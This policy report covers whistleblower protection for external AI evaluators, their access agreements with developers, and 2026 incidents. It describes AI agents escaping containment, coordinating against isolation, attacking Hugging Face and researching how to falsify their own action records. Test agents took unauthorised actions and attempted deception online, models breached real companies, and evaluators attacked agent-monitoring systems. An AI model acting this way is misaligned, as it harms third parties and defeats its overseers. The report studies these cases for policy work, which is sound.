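# Legal protection for external AI evaluators who report new risks to government

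## External evaluators and the ways they work with AI developers

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company that test its models or examine its safety practices. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and much of it takes place before release. Suppose a tester at a small nonprofit finds, a week before a launch, that a new model can plan a working attack on a water utility. The developer, which trains the model and controls access to it, has seen the same result and kept quiet. The tester wants to tell a government office. Whistleblower law usually protects people against their own employers. Her employer has no wish to punish her, but the developer may well want to, and it can cut off the nonprofit's access to its models or sue over a confidentiality agreement. Because the developer never employed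 her, a law based on employment may not apply to it.

### What evaluators do, and who they are

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as how long a software task it can finish on its own. In red teaming, the evaluator attacks a model or its safeguards to see how they fail. In 2025, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two security flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

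A safety audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Evaluators also investigate incidents, reconstructing what happened when a system misbehaved.

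METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, does some of each. For 2026, METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports. It also lists two three-week exercises in which one or two outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Two METR employees and a contractor also investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for that investigation.

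Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly acts against its developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies model behaviour and the quality of the tests that developers run. Irregular is a private company that OpenAI describes as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government. Apollo's legal form is less certain. CNBC places it in a field of evaluators that "mostly operate as nonprofits", but it also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Anyone drafting a rule for nonprofits should check whether it would cover Apollo.

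The reporting problem depends on the evaluator's legal form. When a tester at the UK AISI finds a danger, one government already has the finding, but the institute's agreement with the developer may not allow it to pass the finding to another office or another country. Testers at METR or Irregular work outside government, so a danger they find has not yet reached any government.

### The parts of whistleblower protection

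Whistleblower protection is law that forbids punishing a covered person for a covered report and gives a remedy if the punishment happens. In its simplest form a claim needs five things:

- A covered person. Employees usually qualify. Contractors, volunteers and former staff qualify under some laws and not under others.
- A covered report. Some laws accept only reports of a breach of law, while others also accept a report of a danger that breaks no law. The reporter does not normally have to be right. A reasonable belief is enough, which means that someone with similar knowledge could have believed the same.
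- A covered channel, such as a regulator, the police or an internal hotline. The same words sent to a newspaper may carry no protection.
- Forbidden retaliation, meaning harm done because of the report. Statutes written with employees in mind list dismissal, demotion and the like.
- A remedy, such as reinstatement, back pay or damages.

Even if the tester's report of the water-utility finding and the channel she used both met the law's requirements, she could still have no claim against the developer because she does not work for it. Losing access to an unreleased model is not a dismissal, and the loss falls on the nonprofit, whereas most of these laws are written to protect individuals. The remedies are also a poor fit. A court can order an employer to reinstate a worker, but ordering a company to restore an outside organisation's access to an unreleased model would be unusual at best, and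 would probably require a statute that provides for it.

### Five relationships with a developer

How much legal protection an external evaluator has depends on their relationship with the developer. These relationships fall into five main kinds, which overlap.

Some external evaluators are contractors paid to run tests. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it will directly fund the work of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Contractors are the outsiders most like employees, so a law that extends beyond employees has an obvious reason to include them. But the contract is usually between two companies, and the contractor employs the engineer who finds the problem. A statute that protects "contractors" therefore leaves room to argue about whether it means the firm, the engineer or both.

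Unpaid partners, like paid evaluators, work under an access agreement, the written terms on which a developer lets an evaluator use a non-public model or see internal information. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no compensation for its work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of a model. The terms are not much looser for unpaid partners. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post about the results. CAISI and UK AISI also belong in this group, since OpenAI describes its agreements with them as voluntary. An unpaid partner can therefore owe the developer full confidentiality without clearly being either an employee or a contractor.

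An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a developer, while other evaluators have access for a single test. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can see much of what Anthropic's own risk team sees, but they have no employment contract with Anthropic. Embedded evaluators have the widest gap between what they know and the protection employment law gives them.

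An auditor checks a developer's practices or claims against a stated standard, and a law may license auditors or require developers to use them. For frontier AI, little of this happens in practice yet. California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A developer can still choose and pay such an auditor. But because a legislature defines the auditor's role, it can write the auditor's duties and protection for reporting risks into the same statute.

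An independent researcher tests AI products with the same access as any customer. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products, so a large share of outside scrutiny probably takes this form. The researcher normally holds no confidential material and has agreed only to the terms of service, so they have fewer obligations to breach. The developer can still close their account, and the researcher has no job, fee or negotiated agreement that could bring them under a protective law.

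The same people move between these arrangements. In June 2026 METR published a test of an OpenAI model under a non-disclosure agreement, by late August its staff had worked on OpenAI's premises as incident investigators, and in October it had a team embedded at Anthropic. If legal protection depended on the name of the arrangement, METR's staff could gain or lose it when the paperwork changed, even though the dangers they might uncover would stay much the same.

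### The embedded-evaluator commitments and the White House accord

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The outside researchers who investigated the incident afterwards had only six days on site, two at first and the rest on later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because there was so much material, they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

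In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September with a promise of "employee-like access". On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company commits to four layers of control:

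1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method. The fourth layer matters most to an evaluator with a new danger to report, because the reporting line ends at the company's own board. None of the layers provides for sending findings to a government body, at least in the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories do say that "it may make sense to codify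 these steps into laws or regulations".

Anthropic and OpenAI then signed contracts with external evaluators. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and on 16 November OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the main terms of Anthropic's contract, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of OpenAI's terms.

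| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
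| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
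| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Only evaluators in the top tier, so far just METR, have employee-like access. Faculty may have a conflict of interest through Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

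OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under the accord, and thezvi interprets its silence about Altman's earlier pledge as a retreat from that pledge. The evidence for a retreat on access seems fairly good, because the engagements are short pilots and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

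OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, which affects how a warning could reach Apollo. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell the public so, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. That right helps readers judge the final report but does little for an employee who wants to alert the assessors without her managers knowing. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI had fired three employees for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside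 evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

A contract can permit an evaluator to publish a finding but not to report it to a government body, or the reverse. A redaction that does little damage to a public report might remove technical detail that an official would need to act. Brundage and colleagues recommend that full, unredacted audit reports go to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. NDTV, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio report no term in the autumn agreements that gives the evaluator a right to take a finding to government. Such contracts rarely become public, so an unreported clause may grant this right. Without such a clause, an embedded evaluator would have to rely on whatever protection the general law provides.

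## Why external evaluators may find a risk first

Legal protection for external evaluators matters most if they learn of dangers that a government would otherwise hear about late or not at all. There are good general reasons to expect that they will, but the incidents of summer 2026 only partly support this.

### The argument for outside testers

Evaluators often see a model before the public does, and sometimes in a form the public never gets. When the UK AISI tests a model's skill at cyberattacks, it can switch off the filters that block dangerous behaviour in the released version, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). It therefore learns what the model could do for an attacker who got past the filters, which a regulator who studied only the public product would not learn.

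External evaluators also bring specialist skills and an outside perspective. Brundage and colleagues warn that people in a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves, and an outsider has less reason to. They cite pre-release tests in which the UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch.

An evaluator that works with several developers can compare them. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of their test environments, and some tried to cover their tracks. An employee who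 saw only one company's incidents might have thought the problem was specific to that company. Because the developers supplied so much of the material, METR's work is better evidence that outsiders can recognise a pattern early than that they see each incident first.

A developer's safety team also works for a company that wants to release on time, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. An outside evaluator loses no sales if the launch slips, but it does need the developer's goodwill for the next test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face incident, acknowledges that the investigators' awareness that they might deter companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand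 by their conclusions. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

Finally, an evaluator can check a developer's published claims against its own results. If a developer reports that a model failed a test of hacking skill, but the evaluator has seen the same model pass a similar test, the evaluator has reason to ask questions that an ordinary reader would not think of. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

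### Misconduct that an evaluator could witness

Two organisations have tried to spell out what an evaluator might see. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) is a policy think tank. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a joint commentary on the US bill of that name, list four kinds of misconduct that researchers at evaluation organisations are well placed to observe:

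- the developer reports evaluation results selectively;
- someone sets up an evaluation in a way that predictably understates what the model can do;
- the developer misrepresents results to a regulator;
- the developer releases a system although evaluations flagged substantial risks.

Gitau and colleagues offer no cases. An evaluator would find some of these much easier to recognise than others. Selective reporting is probably the easiest, since the evaluator's own result would be missing from the published document. Understated capability is harder to establish. An evaluator might notice that the developer allowed too little time or too few attempts, and that the model did far better without those limits, but the limits could be due to a rushed schedule rather than bad intent.

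An evaluator could not know that a developer had misled a regulator without knowing what the developer told the regulator, and access to a model does not normally include that information. A release despite flagged risks is publicly visible, but the developer may have added a safeguard after the test without the evaluator seeing it. In most of these situations, an honest evaluator would have little more than a reasonable belief.

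### Three cases from 2026

The best-documented incidents of 2026 concern dangerous behaviour by models, so they provide evidence about whether evaluators notice dangers early, but little about whether evaluators would catch a developer lying.

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that evaluators see a danger first. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July, according to the timeline in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that named the incident as an example. METR's team, which included a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July.

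It is less clear when a federal agency first heard about the incident. Representative Suhas Subramanyam called it unprecedented but said he could not be sure, because companies report such things voluntarily. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes him and describes the outsiders' report, published on 26 August, as the most comprehensive account yet. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. An official who knew only that a break-in had happened could not have judged how worrying it was. In this case the evaluators explained a known event, which is useful to a government but different from alerting it to a new one.

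The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. They could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. The dates OpenAI let them examine excluded a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told reporters that this episode was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

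The UK AISI's test runs fit the argument much better. In July the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, including attempts at deception that nobody had instructed them to make. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The institute had never seen deception and autonomy of this kind so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It found no resulting harm, and the most serious attempts failed.

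The British government therefore knew on the day of discovery, and the public learned on 4 August, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

An evaluator also has to be careful when it uses these runs to compare developers. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 runs and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35 runs. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which is too little evidence to show that one company's model is generally worse than the other's.

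**The Irregular test.** News of this incident took far longer to come out. In May, Irregular was testing Google's Gemini when the model entered protected systems at three real companies. Irregular had designed the exercise around a fictional company, but through human error the invented name overlapped with a real internet domain, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Some test environments also had internet access by mistake. Google said the model stopped each time it realised the target was real, and that it did no damage.

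Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July. That was two to three months after the test. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google detected the incidents itself in July. Both can be true if Google began looking after Irregular's message, but it is uncertain who noticed first. Google also told federal authorities, but the date is unclear.

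The public learned of the incidents on 18 September, after the Journal had contacted Google. Google said they did not require public disclosure because the model had stopped and caused no harm. There is no sign in these accounts that Google silenced Irregular or that Irregular wanted to go to a government office. Still, people at Irregular knew of a real intrusion by a frontier model about seven weeks before the public did. A report from Irregular would have added little if Google had already told the authorities, but otherwise Irregular was one of very few organisations that could have told them.

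Irregular could also see incidents at more than one company. Its tests had led to similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports. It notified the relevant labs in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Anthropic found its own three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, so a developer can evidently find such incidents without an outsider, but only in its own records. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by mid-September Google was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, though someone at Irregular would have known since July that the public record was incomplete.

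All three cases are incidents, so they tend to leave out evaluators' successes. When an evaluator finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before launch, newspapers usually have nothing to report. The cases therefore probably understate how often evaluators notice a problem first, though nobody has published a count that would confirm this.

These incidents also show how a reporting law could miss what evaluators see. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that cited the Hugging Face incident, would require developers to report a short list of severe events, and only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack, the UK AISI's runs and the Irregular test all began in structured tests. If Congress kept that exception, developers could often be exempt from reporting to the government the events that evaluators are most likely to witness.

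### How much an evaluator can see

An evaluator's access limits how good its warnings can be. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor verifies for itself. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 was the highest level reached in practice in January 2026. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and examines risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

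The autumn agreements came after that paper, and METR's access at Anthropic may well be closer to level 2, but most evaluators are probably still at level 1 or below. They can be fairly sure of what a model did in their own tests, but they will often have to infer what the company did with the results. Most of the misconduct that Gitau and colleagues list happens when the company handles those results.

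Time matters as much as access. On their first visit, the Hugging Face investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over its six days on site. They did not understand the complicated way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published an honest report with a central part missing. An evaluator who goes to a government office after a short test may also be missing something central.

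Employees usually know more than evaluators, who depend on them for explanations. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Staff could stop giving such explanations if they think it is risky to talk. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

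A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will be more likely to underperform on purpose. In the summer's incidents the confusion mostly ran the other way, and models treated real targets as part of an exercise. Help Net Security describes how three Claude models reacted in Irregular's faulty environment after signs appeared that their targets were real:

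- Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- A newer research prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The UK AISI is still not certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. An evaluator can therefore report with some confidence what a model did, but with less confidence what it would do in ordinary use. A developer that wants to dismiss the warning will probably challenge that prediction first.

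A report of a new risk may also reveal faults in the evaluator's test. The UK AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had given the agents open internet access and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. Irregular made clear mistakes. An evaluator that reports such an event also reports its own error, perhaps to an office that could hold it responsible. If the law protected only reports about a developer's failings, such an evaluator might have good reason to say nothing, even when the model's behaviour was new and alarming.

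### The claim that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's guide to best practice, calls whistleblower protections "extremely effective" and says that in other industries they surface 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This comparison does not support the case for external evaluators.

Ganz and Koch's only source for their fraud figures is Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 article in the UCLA Law Review. Because that article is about AI accountability, it is probably not where the figures originated. They resemble those in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' surveys, which record how known cases of workplace fraud first came to light, but Ganz and Koch name no survey, year or sample. Before quoting the figures, a drafter should find the original source and check whether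 the whistleblowers included customers and suppliers as well as employees.

The percentages in any such survey are shares of detected fraud, since nobody can count the fraud that goes undetected. They also compare ways of finding fraud and do not measure the effect of legal protection, because people sometimes report without it or stay silent despite it. Showing that protection works would require comparing reporting before and after a law changed, or between places with different laws.

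The comparison fits external evaluators particularly badly. Whistleblowers in a fraud case are often insiders who came across the wrongdoing in their daily work. An external evaluator arrives to check something, with a set scope and limited time, and so resembles an auditor at least as much as a whistleblower. The same figures are also weak evidence that formal checks find little, because internal auditors work for the company and look for different things. Fraud also breaks an existing law and tends to leave records, whereas a dangerous new ability in a model may break no law and leave no record until somebody runs the right test. The UK AISI's July runs are only one case, but they are more relevant than any fraud statistic because the institute found the behaviour by running the test.

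## What discourages evaluators from reporting to government

An evaluator who finds a danger may have several reasons not to report it to government. There is good evidence that confidentiality clauses and the need for future access put evaluators under pressure. The evidence about fees is thinner, and the evidence about lawsuits comes mostly from what the contracts would allow. It is not known how often any of these pressures has stopped a report.

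### Confidentiality clauses and publication review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The tester promises to keep confidential information in strict confidence and "not to disclose it to others". Confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. The tester may use the work for research, but only if OpenAI approves in writing before any publication or disclosure.

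Under these terms, the tester who found the attack on a water utility could not safely show the transcript to anyone, including a government office, which on an ordinary reading is one of the "others". The transcript is confidential because it is the output of an unreleased model, even though her own test produced it.

One excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided that the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception would help a tester whom a statute obliged to report, but probably not one who chose to warn an official. Another exception ends confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, which is far too late for a warning about a launch next week. The excerpts use different names for the tester ("Supplier" in one, "Researcher" in another), so they probably come from different agreements, and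 a given tester may not have both exceptions. Whether a court would enforce a confidentiality clause against a report to government is a separate legal question.

Later agreements vary, even for the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redacted material contained nothing important to its conclusions. Two months after publishing that report, METR accepted tighter terms for a joint review with Redwood Research of OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They also worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, so a reviewer who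 later went to an official could have described a problem but might have had no documents to show.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that disagreements over access and redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore bypass OpenAI's management, but the published terms don't mention any government office. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the models a government is least likely to know about from other sources.

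Developers have real reasons for secrecy. They worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and a detailed account of a new attack might help an attacker. These are much stronger reasons to restrict publication than to restrict confidential reports to a government office that can keep secrets, but the clauses OpenAI published do not distinguish between them.

### Dependence on access and fees

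Evaluators have told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's new auditor laws, that they need to be careful because they want developers "to let us back in", Jefferson Public Radio reports. This is second-hand, and the evaluators are unnamed. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. METR has also admitted that concern about future invitations affected how it drafted the Hugging Face report.

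These statements are good evidence of pressure on what evaluators write, but none of them is about reporting to government. Bypassing the developer to report to government would presumably strain the relationship more than a critical paragraph the developer had already reviewed, so the pressure against it is probably stronger.

Developers can put pressure on evaluators by controlling access, because there are few frontier developers and an evaluator can't do the same work without them. A developer that is unhappy with an evaluator can decline to arrange another test without accusing it of anything. Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in early December, and the two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled. Transluce may therefore be writing up its findings while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next. There is no sign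 that OpenAI has used this decision as a threat, but Transluce will know that it is pending. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, says that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope.

If a tester reports a risk to an official and the developer cuts off her nonprofit's access in response, colleagues who had no part in the report would lose their projects too. Some of the pressure to stay quiet may therefore come from her own employer.

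Fees are a more familiar conflict of interest. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a paid evaluator may still want the next contract. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. AI developers also choose who evaluates them, though she gives no example of an AI evaluator that softened a finding for a fee. She proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed.

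An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on the developer. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, provides devices and a workspace, and decides on every request for more access. For nonprofits like Transluce and METR, losing access is probably a bigger worry than losing fees. A commercial tester with several developers as clients, such as Irregular, has more to lose in fees. California's expert panel has suggested that state officials could assign evaluators to developers, which would make evaluators less dependent on developers for both fees and access.

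### Lawsuits and other punishment

A developer could sue an evaluator for breaking its access agreement. Under OpenAI's published terms, a trade secret stays confidential for as long as it remains a trade secret. A small nonprofit would have to pay lawyers even if it won. This risk follows from the contracts, but there is little evidence of how much it deters evaluators. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Saurous mentioned lawsuits in the remarks reporters quoted.

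Press accounts of evaluators' troubles in autumn 2026 do not describe a developer punishing an external evaluator for reporting to government, though they may have missed a case. Even if no such case exists, that would not show that evaluators can report safely. Very few evaluators may ever have gone to an official without the developer's consent, so developers may have had almost nobody to punish. A developer can also retaliate by letting its agreement with an evaluator lapse, which leaves no court record and may look like an ordinary business decision.

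The silence is not proof of suppression either. Evaluators may be passing concerns to officials without any trouble, and neither they nor the officials would have much reason to announce it. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing how many reports evaluators have made and what happened to their access afterwards.

### Not knowing which office to tell

The problem of where to report predates embedded evaluation. In June 2024, a proposal for a US clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities described a "reporting gap", in which people inside and outside AI companies who discovered such capabilities had several reasons not to tell the government. Definitions of a dangerous capability were vague, so a company might withhold a report for fear that legal protection would not cover it. No agency was clearly responsible for newer risks, such as models deceiving people or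 acting on their own. The proposal recommended that Congress choose a single coordinator to receive reports and pass them to the agencies able to act. It also called for clearer law for people reporting from outside government, and for developers to set up procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers.

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report certain information to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and its expert panel wants to cut that to 48 hours. These rules apply to developers, though, and don't specify where an outside tester can take a finding that the developer has kept to itself.

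The position of the tester with the water-utility finding has improved less. She could plausibly approach CAISI, the FBI, a federal agency responsible for infrastructure or a state office. If she picks one that the relevant whistleblower law does not list, she may lose whatever protection she had. In 2024, no government body was clearly responsible for the risks of deception and autonomous action. OpenAI's agents displayed both when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

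Internal channels can be confusing too. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites reports of AI safety violations, but it tells members of its "extended workforce" to go to their primary employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. An unpaid evaluator might be unsure whether she is part of that workforce.

Not knowing whom to call may discourage evaluators from reporting to government, and a government could remove much of this barrier fairly easily by naming an office. But the evidence for the barrier is mostly inferred from how the system is set up. Evaluators have spoken publicly about it much less than about access and relationships.

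### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's account, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, is the fullest from both sides.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot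 read. He says he removed company secrets from a proposal on this and shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The team saw that some of them had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material, and METR has since hired him. All three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, but their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

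- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking. The three researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.
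- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Contact with METR plays no part in that explanation, although she has warned former colleagues that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

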